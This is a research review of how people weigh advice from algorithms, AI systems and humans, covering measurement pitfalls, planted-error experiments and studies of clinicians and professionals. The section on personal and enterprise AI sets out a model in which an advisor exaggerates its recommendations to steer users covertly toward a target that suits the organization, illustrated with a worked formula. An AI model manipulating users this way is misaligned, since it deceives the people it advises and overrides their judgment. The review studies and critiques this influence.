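Whether people give an algorithm more weight than a human also depends on who the human is. In a stock-forecasting experiment by Önkal and colleagues, described in *Context of advice*, people gave less weight to advice from a statistical model than to identical advice from a human expert. The human advice in Logg and colleagues' main experiments came from ordinary participants or, in some forecasts, from members of a forecasting tournament. Bailey and colleagues' finding that perceived quality predicts weight could explain both results, if people rank an algorithm above a stranger but below an expert. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with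 or without justification* (2025) cites studies that found aversion to algorithms, appreciation of them, and neither. An organization could therefore change its staff's weight of advice by describing a program differently, even if the program and the staff's own assessments stayed the same.

### Professionals and high stakes

Logg and colleagues' last main experiment compared 301 online participants with 70 U.S. national security professionals. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and estimated the chances that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year, and that the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017.

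The professionals moved less toward advice than the online participants did, and their weights were below the 0.3 typical of earlier experiments. The online participants gave more weight to advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, but the professionals heavily discounted advice under either label. The professionals' forecasts were about as accurate as the online participants' when the advice was labeled as human, but less accurate when it was labeled as algorithmic. Logg and colleagues attribute this lower accuracy to the professionals' discounting of the algorithmic advice.

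The professionals may have resisted the advice because they knew something relevant or because they were unwilling to revise an answer they had already given, and their accuracy doesn't show which. The advice gave sanctions a 12% chance, but they were imposed on December 29, 2016, so anyone who started at 40% and ignored the advice would have made a better forecast than someone who adopted it. On the Tesla question, the advice was 20% and deliveries fell 3,770 short of the target, so staying at 40% would have produced a worse forecast than adopting the advice.

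Comparing the tasks would be more informative. Logg and colleagues chose two political questions that they expected the professionals to feel knowledgeable about, and two other tasks that they expected them not to. If the professionals resisted advice only on politics, they were probably relying on their knowledge, but habit would be a better explanation if they resisted it just as much on the photograph. The main statistical test combined all four tasks, so it cannot separate these possibilities. The groups also differed in ways other than expertise. For example, 67 of the 70 professionals were men, compared with about half of the online group.

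Other professionals have been more willing to take advice. Løhre and Halkjelsvik describe a study by Pálfi and colleagues in which general practitioners estimated the probability that hypothetical patients had cancer, saw an algorithm's estimate and answered again. They gave the algorithm a mean weight of 0.54. These doctors kept less of their first estimates than the security professionals did, but they did not necessarily exercise less judgment. The algorithm had been validated for cancer risk, and a doctor who considers its estimate carefully may have good reason to move halfway toward it.

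The contestants on the Norwegian game show gave advice a similar weight, 0.58. They were playing on national television for up to 100,000 kroner (about $10,000). Løhre and Halkjelsvik consider several explanations for the high figure, including the stakes, the difficulty of the tasks, the public setting and contestants having asked for the advice. However, in the final round, contestants with more money at stake gave advice no more weight than those with less. Contestants tended to save their requests for the last two rounds, when they had little choice about using them. They gave advice about the same weight in those rounds (0.59) as in the first five (0.54).

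Contestants also gave the three sources similar weights (0.53 for family and friends, 0.63 for celebrities and 0.61 for the average answer of viewers in the contestant's home town), and the differences were not statistically significant. The home-town average is the closest to algorithmic advice because it was a statistic, with no one in the studio to offend. Politeness toward the people present therefore seems unlikely to fully explain the high weights.

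Taking advice barely improved the contestants' accuracy. They and their advisors erred in the same direction about 80% of the time, so combining their estimates corrected few mistakes. One analysis found that contestants gave advice less weight after winning more rounds on their own, which would suggest that they were comparing the advisor's judgment with their own record, but another found no such relationship. The high average weight on advice might reflect doubt about strange questions, or a wish not to lose alone in front of a national audience.

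### Personal and enterprise AI

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, compared advice from an organization's own AI system, an outside personal AI assistant and a human expert. For a university course assignment, 69 participants played city managers in an online game and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant program. The researchers had fixed every recommendation in advance, so no real AI system or expert produced the advice.

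Participants gave the enterprise AI a mean weight of 0.38, the personal AI 0.41 and the human expert 0.44. None of these differences was statistically significant. Each source also came with different tasks in a fixed order, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of the label. The results provide no clear evidence that people favored humans or AI.

Liu and Sinchaisri also calculated the weights by fitting one value per source across all rounds, which gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first estimate. By this method, the enterprise AI had the highest weight, at 0.65, and the other sources each had 0.55. Depending on the method, an auditor could report from the same rounds that people kept either 62% or 35% of their own judgment when using the enterprise system.

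In some rounds, participants saw the organization's recommendation but had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal assistant's. They obtained the assistant's advice in 51% of rounds with four-character codes and 25% of rounds with ten-character codes. Twenty participants did not obtain it in any of the 10 rounds that required a code. Weight of advice does not measure whether people choose to consult a system, because it covers only advice they have seen.

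The paper's theoretical model exposes a more serious problem. In the model, an advisor knows a person's first estimate and how much weight they give to advice, and can choose a recommendation to steer them toward a target. The target may be the truth, but it may also be whatever suits the organization. If the person consults no one else, the advisor can reach the target exactly by recommending

first estimate + (target − first estimate) / weight of advice

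Suppose a person starts at 100, the advisor's target is 140 and the weight of advice is 0.4. The advisor recommends 200, and the person moves 40% of the way there, to 140. If the person had started at 110, the advisor would have recommended 185 and the person would again have finished at 140. The person's own assessment has no effect on the outcome because the advisor adjusts the recommendation to cancel it, even though a weight of only 0.4 looks like considerable independence.

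This requires an advisor who can predict both the first estimate and the weight, and a person who gives extreme advice as much weight as moderate advice. According to *Context of advice*, several experiments found that people discount advice more heavily when it is far from their first estimate, but others found the opposite.

Liu and Sinchaisri tested a simpler adjustment that was not tailored to each person's weight of advice. To bring participants closer to the correct answer, they changed the enterprise system's recommendation to offset the personal assistant's error. Participants did not know about the adjustment. Their average error was 24.9 with it and 30.3 without it, but the difference was too uncertain to establish that the adjustment worked.

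### Conversations with language models

An advisor in a conversation can influence someone without naming a number, so researchers may have to compare people's decisions with those of others who received no advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) made this comparison for charitable donations. Participants preferred the AI's advice to human advice, but final donations did not differ between the groups that received AI advice, human advice or no advice.

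When the researchers gave the donation decision to the language model directly, it donated the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. Talking with the model did not lead participants to make the same choice. In the full sample, donations did not differ between people advised by the AI and people advised by humans, but the two groups differed in how much they said the advice had changed their minds. Self-reported influence may therefore be a poor guide to whether people's decisions changed. Equal group averages also don't show that each person decided independently, since the advice may have led some people to give more and others to give less.

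*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* reports that ChatGPT's moral advice influenced people even when it came without reasons. ChatGPT's arguments could not have persuaded the people who received no reasons, though they may have thought of their own.

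## What an average weight of advice conceals

In a study by Logg and colleagues, participants who thought an algorithm had estimated a man's weight gave its advice a mean weight of 0.45. Very different individual responses can produce the same mean. Suppose ten people start with an estimate of 100 and see advice of 140. If all ten settle on 120, the mean weight of advice is 0.5. If five keep their estimate of 100 and five adopt the advice of 140, the mean is also 0.5.

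### Declining, adopting and compromising

Weights of advice tend to cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, credit Soll and Larrick with pointing this out and propose a two-stage model to account for it. In the first stage, a person declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise. Only a person who compromises reaches the second stage, which settles how far they move. The model has four parameters:

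- η₁, the probability of declining (a weight of 0)
- η₂, the probability of adopting (a weight of 1)
- μ, the mean weight among compromises
- φ, the precision, or how tightly the compromises cluster around μ

The weights of compromises follow a beta distribution, which is confined to values between 0 and 1. If μ is 0.4, a φ of 10 gives them a standard deviation of about 0.15, and a φ of 2 gives them one of about 0.28. The overall mean weight is

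η₂ + (1 − η₁ − η₂)μ

Different behavior can produce the same average weight of advice. The invented figures below show two ways 100 people could produce the rise from 0.30 to 0.45 that Logg and colleagues found when they changed the label on the advice from human to algorithmic.

| | Decline | Adopt | Compromise | Mean among compromises | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
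| Algorithm label, more adoptions | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Algorithm label, larger compromises | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0.7 | 0.45 |

Each parameter in the model has its own regression equation, so a label's effect on the choice to adopt advice can be estimated separately from its effect on the size of compromises. When Himmelstein and Budescu reanalyzed Logg and colleagues' data, they found that the preference for algorithms came from people adopting algorithmic advice outright more often. Those who compromised did not move further toward it.

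This was true of experts as well as ordinary participants, which is surprising because the security professionals in Logg and colleagues' study heavily discounted advice under both labels. Both findings could hold if few professionals adopted any advice. A rise in adoptions from, say, 2% to 6% would add at most 0.04 to the mean weight of advice, which would be hard to detect in a group of 70.

The share of people who fully adopt the advice tells us more about control than the mean does. If someone starts at 100 and compromises at 120, a different first estimate would probably have led to a different final one. Someone who adopts advice of 140 finishes at 140 whether they started at 100 or 130, as long as they would have adopted it in both cases. In the table, 25 people discard their first estimate entirely if the label increases adoptions, compared with 10 if it enlarges compromises.

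Fully adopting advice does not prove that a person stopped using their own judgment. Himmelstein and Budescu describe the first stage as a low-effort decision and the second as a high-effort one, but the model uses the estimates and the advice, so the amount of effort is an interpretation.

Low averages are just as ambiguous. *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) reports that people in three earlier studies revised their forecasts only about half the time, whether the advice came from human experts, an algorithm or a combination. If half of a group ignores the advice, a group mean of 0.25 conceals that the other half gave it a mean weight of 0.5, as much as they gave their own estimates. Helmer and colleagues used the same kind of model to analyze 49 studies and found large differences between people as well as between studies.

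### Missing and unstable values

Weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and unstable when the two are close. Suppose a person's second answer differs from their first by 2 only because they rounded it. If the advice was 40 away from the first answer, the rounding produces a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, depending on whether it moved the answer toward or away from the advice. If the advice was 2 away, the weight is 1 or −1, which looks like the person fully adopted the advice or deliberately moved away from it.

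Researchers often drop cases with small gaps. They also truncate the weights, replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Truncation can make advice appear influential when it had no influence. Suppose the advice is 2 units from a person's initial estimate in each of two cases. The person ignores it, but happens to move 2 units toward it in one case and 2 units away in the other. The raw weights are 1 and −1, which correctly average 0. After truncation they are 1 and 0, which average 0.5.

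These choices don't always matter. Liu and Sinchaisri recalculated their averages with several minimum gaps, with and without truncation. The average for the human expert stayed between 0.42 and 0.45, and the averages for the two AI sources varied even less. But forecasts in their game could run from 0 to 1,000, and only three of 414 rounds had a gap of less than five. On a ten-point risk scale, small gaps would be much more common.

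In experiments with two options, researchers may choose not to measure how participants respond to advice that matches their own answer. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) describes a study in which participants made a yes-or-no decision and saw a machine learning model's advice only if it differed from theirs. Showing matching advice seemed redundant because none of the ten students in a trial run had changed an answer that matched the advice. The researchers told participants about this rule, so those who saw no advice could infer that the model's advice matched their answer. The study did not record any reassurance they took from this.

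Leaving out cases of agreement also hides how many decisions the advice affected. Suppose a police officer's first scores match a program's in 90 of 100 reports, and a colleague's match in 20. Each moves halfway toward the program's score when they differ, so both have a mean weight of 0.5. But the officer changed 10 scores, while the colleague changed 80. The mean also doesn't show whether the officer reached the 90 matching scores by, for example, reading each file closely or entering the most common score every time.

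### The gap between estimate and advice

The weight people give advice depends on how far it is from their own estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments on this. In the first, 27 students made 60 estimates of the airline distance between European capitals. They believed their advisor had ranked seventh out of 100 people in an earlier experiment, but a computer generated the advice by raising or lowering each student's own first estimate by between 5% and 75%.

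The students ignored the closest advice in about 80% of cases. They became much less likely to ignore advice as the gap widened to 20%, but wider gaps made little further difference. On the curve that Schultze and colleagues fitted, the average weight was roughly 0.14 for advice 5% away, 0.3 at 20% and 0.35 at 50%, then slowly declined. Weights were also low for both near and far advice in the other experiments, including one in which students estimated the calories in foods.

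Yaniv's earlier experiments suggested that weight falls as the gap between the advice and a person's own answer grows, but they sorted advice into only three categories (near, intermediate and far), too few to reveal a rise within the nearest one. Schultze and colleagues suggest that people have a region of practical equivalence, a range within which they treat advice as the same as their own answer and see no reason to change it.

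This makes it risky to compare average weights. Suppose staff behave like these students, and their employer switches from a program whose outputs are typically 50% away from the staff's first estimates to one whose outputs are typically 5% away. Their average weight would fall from about 0.35 to 0.14. An auditor might conclude that the staff had become more independent, although they would be responding to advice just as before.

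If the weight people give advice depends on how far it is from their first estimate, one minus the weight may not show how much of that estimate survives. Suppose someone ignores advice within 10% of their first estimate and otherwise moves 40% of the way toward it. If they start at 95 and see advice of 100, they stay at 95. Their weight of 0 implies that the result depends entirely on their own estimate, so starting 15 lower should mean finishing 15 lower. But if they started at 80, the gap would be wide enough for them to use the advice, and they would move to 88, finishing only 7 lower.

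Although the weight leveled off, the students kept moving further as the gap grew, almost in proportion to it, even when the advice was 75% away. Exaggerated advice can therefore move people further, at least within that range, which makes the kind of steering that Liu and Sinchaisri modeled more plausible.

### The best weight

The weight of advice that gives the most accurate final estimate depends on how accurate the person and the advisor are, and on whether they make the same mistakes, so no single weight marks the point at which a person relies on advice too much.

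Suppose neither the person nor the advisor is biased, so that their errors average zero, and that their errors are independent. Let J be the variance of the person's errors (the average squared error) and A the variance of the advisor's. If the person gives the advice a weight of w, the error variance of the final estimate is

(1 − w)²J + w²A

This is smallest where its derivative, −2(1 − w)J + 2wA, equals zero, which gives

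w = J / (J + A)

If the person is typically off by 20 and the advisor by 10, then J is 400, A is 100 and the best weight is 0.8. With that weight, the final estimate is typically off by about 9, compared with 10 for adopting the advice and 11 for weighting the two estimates equally.

Two people who work from the same file will probably share some errors, as will a person and a program. If C is the covariance of their errors, which equals the correlation multiplied by the two typical errors, the best weight becomes

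w = (J − C) / (J + A − 2C)

| Person's typical error | Advisor's typical error | Best weight, independent errors | Best weight, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.2 | 0 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the less accurate person should adopt the advice unchanged and the more accurate one should ignore it. A weight of 1 or 0 could therefore come from someone who has worked out exactly how much their own estimate adds, so a weight of 0 does not necessarily show stubbornness.

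People seldom know how accurate they are compared with an advisor, and misjudging this can make careful weighting worse than splitting the difference. Suppose the person's error variance, J, is 150 and the advisor's, A, is 100, so the best weight on the advice is 0.6. Someone who overrates their relative accuracy by a factor of three will behave as though J were 50 and use a weight of one third. Their error variance will be about 78, compared with 62.5 from splitting the difference. If J is 900, however, the same misjudgment leads to a weight of 0.75 and an error variance of 112.5, compared with 250 from splitting the difference and 100 from adopting the advice.

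A person whose weight is far from the best one may be honestly mistaken about whether they or the advisor is more accurate. Someone who always uses 0.5 may be following a sensible rule for when they don't know who is more accurate, or may not be thinking about the advice at all. Evidence that a person's weight changes with the relative quality of the advice would be more useful than the average weight, but it would still show attention to the advisor rather than to the case.

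The right weight also depends on how many people contributed to the first estimate. Schultze and colleagues (2019) argue that groups should give the same advice less weight than individuals do, because a group's estimate already combines several opinions. If everyone's opinion counts equally, a person working alone should give one advisor a weight of 1/2, a pair 1/3, and a panel of three 1/4. An organization that starts having two officers score each report together should expect their weight of advice to fall, even if they take the program as seriously as before.

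### Confidence and learning

Advice can influence a person without moving their estimate. The students in Schultze and colleagues' airline experiment rated their confidence before and after seeing the advice. When the advice was close to their own estimate, they hardly moved toward it, but it made them more confident in their answers. This increase in confidence was smaller when the advice was further from their estimate, and it disappeared when the difference was about 35–40%.

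In a workplace, greater confidence can change what a person does next. An officer might give a report a risk score of 6 out of 10 and plan to telephone the woman before finalizing it. If the program also produces a 6, the officer may feel reassured and close the file without calling, even though the call might have changed the score. The program has then affected the decision, but the weight of advice is undefined because the program's score matches the officer's initial score.

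Advice can also change people's first estimates. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, tested whether advice on one problem improves people's unaided estimates on the next. Their first experiment again used distances between European capitals. The analysis included 189 students, who all estimated ten distances without advice and then 20 new ones. For the new distances, one group received advice from the same earlier participant throughout, another from a randomly chosen participant each time, and a third received none. The third group controlled for improvement through practice alone.

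Across three experiments, advice improved people's first estimates on later questions, particularly when the advice was accurate, and people did not need to be told how accurate the advisor was. Schultze and colleagues suggest that people recalibrate, so someone whose distance estimates are regularly longer than the advisor's may start giving shorter ones. They also warn that a person repeatedly advised by the same inaccurate advisor could pick up that advisor's errors.

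Weight of advice misses this influence because it measures only the movement from the first estimate. Suppose an officer would score a certain kind of case at 60 out of 100, but the program scores it at 80. After a year of seeing the program's scores, the officer gives such cases a first estimate of 75, then moves halfway to 80 and settles on 77.5, a weight of 0.5. Measured from the original 60, however, the officer has moved 17.5 of the 20 points, or 0.875 of the distance. If the officer then began to ignore the program because its scores were so close to the first estimates, the weight would fall to 0, but the final score would still be 75, 15 points above the original.

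Officers can learn from the program in this way without losing control. An officer who has learned which facts predict violence may assess each file better than before, and would still give a different score if the facts were different. But if the officer has only learned to add 15 points to everything, they have absorbed the program's general level without learning anything about particular cases. Researchers can tell the two apart by looking at how the first estimates vary with the contents of the files. To show that the program caused the change, they also need a comparison group that did not use it.

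### Distributions and regression weights

The simplest remedy for a misleading average is to report the whole distribution, including how many weights are 0 and how many are 1. Studies should also report results for each person. If 100 people each make ten estimates, an even split between weights of 0 and 1 could mean that everyone adopts the advice half the time, or that 50 people always adopt it and 50 never do. Only the second pattern would suggest that half the people routinely give up their own estimates. Neither pattern would show whether people who adopted the advice had checked it, and the data would still omit cases where someone's first estimate already matched the advice.

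Another approach is to fit one regression to all the cases, predicting the final estimate from the first estimate and the advice, instead of calculating a ratio for each case. If the weights must add up to 1, the fitted weight of advice is an average of the individual weights, with each case counted in proportion to the square of its gap. Suppose a person has a weight of 1 in a case with a gap of 2 and a weight of 0.1 in a case with a gap of 40. The ordinary average is 0.55, but the regression gives about 0.10 because the case with the larger gap counts 400 times as much. Small slips on close cases therefore have little effect on the regression, but the two methods can give different answers from the same data, as they did for Liu and Sinchaisri.

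Mixed-effects regression estimates an average weight for the group while allowing each person's weight to differ, and it can also handle several pieces of advice at once. Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2023), in *Novel Insights Into the Wisdom of Crowds by Process-Consistent Modeling*, applied it to data from several experiments, including one by Logg and colleagues. Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2024) report that the preference for algorithms appeared again, so it does not seem to have been a product of the ratio. They found no evidence that people weighted multiple pieces of advice differently.

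A regression weight can still conceal a mixture of responses to advice. If the advice is always equally far from the first estimate, a person who alternates between ignoring it and adopting it has a regression weight of 0.5, just like a person who always splits the difference. Himmelstein and Budescu's two-stage model can tell these people apart, but it cannot use cases in which the first estimate and the advice are identical, because the weight of advice is undefined in those cases.

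A regression can include cases where the officer's first score matches the program's, but they provide almost no information about whose estimate mattered. If both start at 70 and the officer finishes at 70, every possible division of the weight fits equally well. Cases of near agreement are only slightly more informative. When the two scores are 2 points apart, an officer who gives the program a weight of 0.2 and one who gives it 0.8 will finish 1.2 points apart, a difference that rounding could erase. The more closely an officer's first scores track the program's, the less we can learn from any of these methods about whether the final scores depend on the officer's estimates or the program's.

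## Experiments that record a first answer and plant errors

Ordinary work produces few informative disagreements, because a competent person and a good program usually give the same answer. Researchers can produce more by recording a person's answer before showing the advice, then making some of the advice deliberately wrong.

### First answer, advice, final answer

The experiment follows the three steps of the judge-advisor design, except that the researchers arrange for some of the advice to be wrong. Because they know the correct answers, they can mark the first answer, the advice and the final answer as right or wrong.

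Planting errors makes disagreement more common. A police officer and a program that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, disagree on about 18 reports in 100. If researchers make half the advice wrong, the two will disagree on about 50.

Planting errors also makes disagreements easier to interpret. A person may reject many of a program's natural errors just by checking its confidence display. But if researchers assign the errors at random and present all the advice the same way, only the case itself can reveal which advice is wrong. Someone who accepts correct advice more often than wrong advice must then be using their own assessment of the case.

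*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early planted-error experiment in which Mosier and colleagues (1992) gave pilots in a simulated engine fire an automated checklist with an instruction to shut down the engine that was not burning. Although cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, 75% of the pilots followed it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. This comparison partly substitutes for a recorded first answer, because it suggests how many pilots would have shut down the wrong engine without the automated advice. That advice seems to account for about 50 of the 75 percentage points.

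Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite available evidence against it. In the weak kind, people don't look at the contrary evidence. In the strong kind, they look at it and follow the advice anyway. Two pilots might shut down the same engine on mistaken automated advice, one without checking the instruments and the other after reading them correctly. Only the second gave up a correct assessment, because the first never made one.

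### Eight patterns and three sets of labels

Marking each of the three answers as right or wrong gives eight possible patterns. Raees and Papangelis describe three schemes for labeling them. The traditional scheme uses the terms over-reliance and under-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed one based on whether people distinguish correct from incorrect advice. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) proposed one based on technology dominance, meaning a system's influence, good or bad, on a person's decision.

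| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Schemmer and colleagues | Technology dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
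| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | No label | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional labels ignore the first answer. An officer who wrongly thinks the risk is low and keeps that answer after seeing a wrong score of "low" counts as over-relying on the program, even though the officer might have given the same answer without it. An officer who correctly thinks the risk is high but switches to "low" after seeing that score gets the same label, although only this second officer's decision shows any influence from the program.

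Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the person's first answer and the system's advice are both right or both wrong. When a question has only two possible answers, these are the cases in which the two agree.

The dominance labels make more sense if the adjective describes accuracy and the noun describes control. Otherwise, it seems odd to call correcting a mistake on good advice "beneficial over-reliance". The noun is "self-reliance" whenever people keep their own answer against the advice, "over-reliance" whenever they give it up for the advice, and "under-reliance" whenever they abandon an answer that the system shared. The noun "reliance" fits less well for answers that the person and the system shared from the start, because the person may not have relied on the system at all.

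### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues summarize the disagreements in two numbers. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects after receiving correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that the person keeps after receiving wrong advice.

Suppose an officer assesses 40 reports as "high" or "low" risk, and researchers have planted errors in 12 of the program's scores. The officer's first answer matches the program's score in 24 reports, and the officer confirms all 24. The other 16 turn out as follows:

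| | Kept the first answer | Switched to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, advice correct | 2 | 6 |
| First answer right, advice wrong | 3 | 5 |

Relative AI reliance is 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75. Relative self-reliance is 3/(3 + 5), or about 0.38. The officer accepted 35 of the 40 scores, an acceptance rate of 87.5%, and switched in 11 of the 16 disagreements, a switch fraction of 0.69.

Neither relative measure means much alone, because someone who always switches has a relative AI reliance of 1 and someone who never switches has a relative self-reliance of 1. If a person switches in a share d of disagreements whether or not the advice is correct, relative AI reliance is d and relative self-reliance is 1 − d, so the two add up to 1 however often the person switches. The officer's total of 1.125 is weak evidence that the officer told good advice from bad, because accepting one more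 planted error would have lowered relative self-reliance to 0.25 and the total to exactly 1.

The disease-screening experiment by von Felten and colleagues shows why the total matters. Each of the 46 participants screened 60 cases with each of two versions of the AI. The researchers trained one version on equal numbers of cold, influenza and dengue cases and the other mostly on dengue cases, which made it diagnose dengue too often. They chose the cases so that exactly half of the advice from each version was wrong.

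| AI version | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced training data | 0.55 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| Mostly dengue | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

By relative self-reliance alone, participants defended their own judgment better against the lopsided AI. But they also rejected nearly all of its useful corrections, and the total below 1 is no evidence that they could tell its good advice from its bad. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the bias and stopped relying on the AI. An even simpler explanation may be that the instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe, so a participant could have rejected every dengue diagnosis without looking at the symptoms. That rule would keep right first answers when the diagnosis was wrong, but also wrong ones when it was right.

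The researchers also grouped participants, calling them "collaborative" if both measures were above 0.33, which the researchers treated as the chance level. With the balanced AI, 20 people met this standard. But someone who tossed a coin in every disagreement would also meet it, scoring about 0.5 on both measures.

Because there are three possible diagnoses, a participant can also switch from their own wrong answer to a different wrong answer from the AI, and neither measure counts these cases. For example, a participant might first answer influenza for a patient who has a cold, then switch to dengue when the AI recommends it.

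The AI came to influence even the first answers. As the trials with the lopsided version went on, participants increasingly chose dengue before seeing the advice. The researchers added this analysis after registering their plans, so it is exploratory, but the result fits Schultze and colleagues' finding that advice changes people's later first estimates.

### From novices to clinicians

Most experiments of this kind provide little evidence about professionals. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 were sequential, meaning that participants answered before and after the advice, but 20 used novices. Many set tasks outside participants' knowledge, and seven simulated the AI. The average study had about 309 participants. Novices may follow the advice because they have little expertise to defend, or resist it because nothing depends on the answer, while an officer with years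 of experience and a caseload might do neither.

Researchers have not settled on one measure either. Ten studies in the review used the traditional scheme, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' scheme, and two used technology dominance. Since 20 studies were sequential, some must have recorded first answers and then applied labels that don't take them into account.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), applied the eight patterns to four studies of clinicians. Cabitza, who developed the dominance labels, is a co-author. The paper reports a total of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, although the groups it describes add up to 314 people. In each study, clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis or markings, and answered again. The MRI, ECG and endoscopy studies simulated an AI with a chosen accuracy, while the X-ray study used a trained model that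 made its own errors.

| Study | Clinicians and cases | AI accuracy | Final agreement with AI | Changed to AI's answer, share of all cases | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 clinicians, up to 90 clips | 80% | 81% | 7% | 0.13 |
| ECG traces | 21 clinicians, 20 traces | 70% | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 clinicians, 12 images | 78% | 72% | 19% | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 clinicians, 120 scans | 80% | 71% | 3% | 0.00 |

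The influence index measures how much the advice increased agreement between clinician and AI, adjusted for chance agreement. In the X-ray study, clinicians switched to the AI's answer in 19% of cases and away from it in about 5%. They agreed with the AI in 72% of cases after the advice, so they had agreed with it in about 58% before. If the two possible answers are equally common, chance produces 50% agreement, and the adjusted score is roughly twice the agreement rate minus 1. That gives 0.16 before the advice and 0.44 after it. The difference, 0.28, is close to the reported index of 0.27.

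The same arithmetic gives an approximate switch fraction for each group. The X-ray readers initially disagreed with the AI in about 42% of cases and switched to its answer in 19% of all cases, or about 45% of disagreements. The MRI readers initially disagreed in about 29% of cases and switched in 3% of all cases, or about 10% of disagreements. An auditor who saw only the final agreement rates of 72% and 71% would have thought the two groups nearly identical.

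Campagner and colleagues also compare the direction of the changes. MRI readers mostly kept their first answers, whether the advice was right or wrong. When the advice was correct, the odds that they would keep a wrong answer were about seven times the odds that they would correct it, and they almost never abandoned a right answer for wrong advice. Roughly converted from the published odds ratios, their relative AI reliance was probably around 0.13 and their relative self-reliance around 0.98, while both measures seem to have been above 0.8 for the X-ray readers. The X-ray readers changed their answers much more often, mainly when the advice was right, which suggests that they were weighing it against the image.

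Campagner and colleagues regard the MRI result as a problem and recommend an information campaign to make these clinicians more aware of what the technology can do. The result looks better as evidence that the radiologists kept control, because a different first reading would almost always have led to a different final one. They also had little reason to defer to the AI as a general policy, since they were right 79% of the time on their own and the AI was right 80%.

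The X-ray result is the most striking of the four, but it comes from the smallest study, in which seven people read 12 images and made only 84 final decisions. The AI also displayed a map of the areas that had influenced its diagnosis, so readers might have spotted its errors by noticing a badly placed highlight rather than by reading the image themselves. The MRI figure of zero is also uncertain, because when Campagner and colleagues divided the same radiologists by expertise, confidence or skill, every group had a small positive influence index, between 0.03 and 0.18.

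In the ECG study, novices who saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation changed their answer in about a quarter of cases, whereas experts did so in fewer than a tenth. Novices had more mistakes to correct, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean they thought less about the advice.

### Overseers with a discriminatory AI

Advice can also be wrong because it is unfair. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. One group decided alone. A second saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, favoring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told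 the second and third groups which kind of AI they had.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favored women over otherwise similar men. The fair AI removed this preference, and the discriminatory AI reversed it. But even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI.

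Before making any choices, participants stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. The AI shifted their decisions, but these preferences predicted choices equally well in all three groups, which is unusually direct evidence of retained judgment. However, the preferences were partly prejudices, and participants sometimes overrode the fair AI to favor the gender or nationality they preferred, which would have counted as human oversight in an override rate.

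Gaudeul and colleagues compared groups and did not record a first answer for each pair, so their results show that the AI changed decisions on average but not which decisions it changed.

### Cognitive surrender to chatbots

*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. Across three preregistered experiments, 1,372 people completed 9,593 trials of an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems with tempting wrong answers. Some worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or a wrong one that, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026), sounded confident.

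Shaw described results from the first experiment in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Participants opened the chat on more than half of the trials. When they did, they followed correct advice over 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time. People working alone got about 46% of the problems right, compared with 71% when the chatbot was correct and 31% when it was faulty. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it was wrong.

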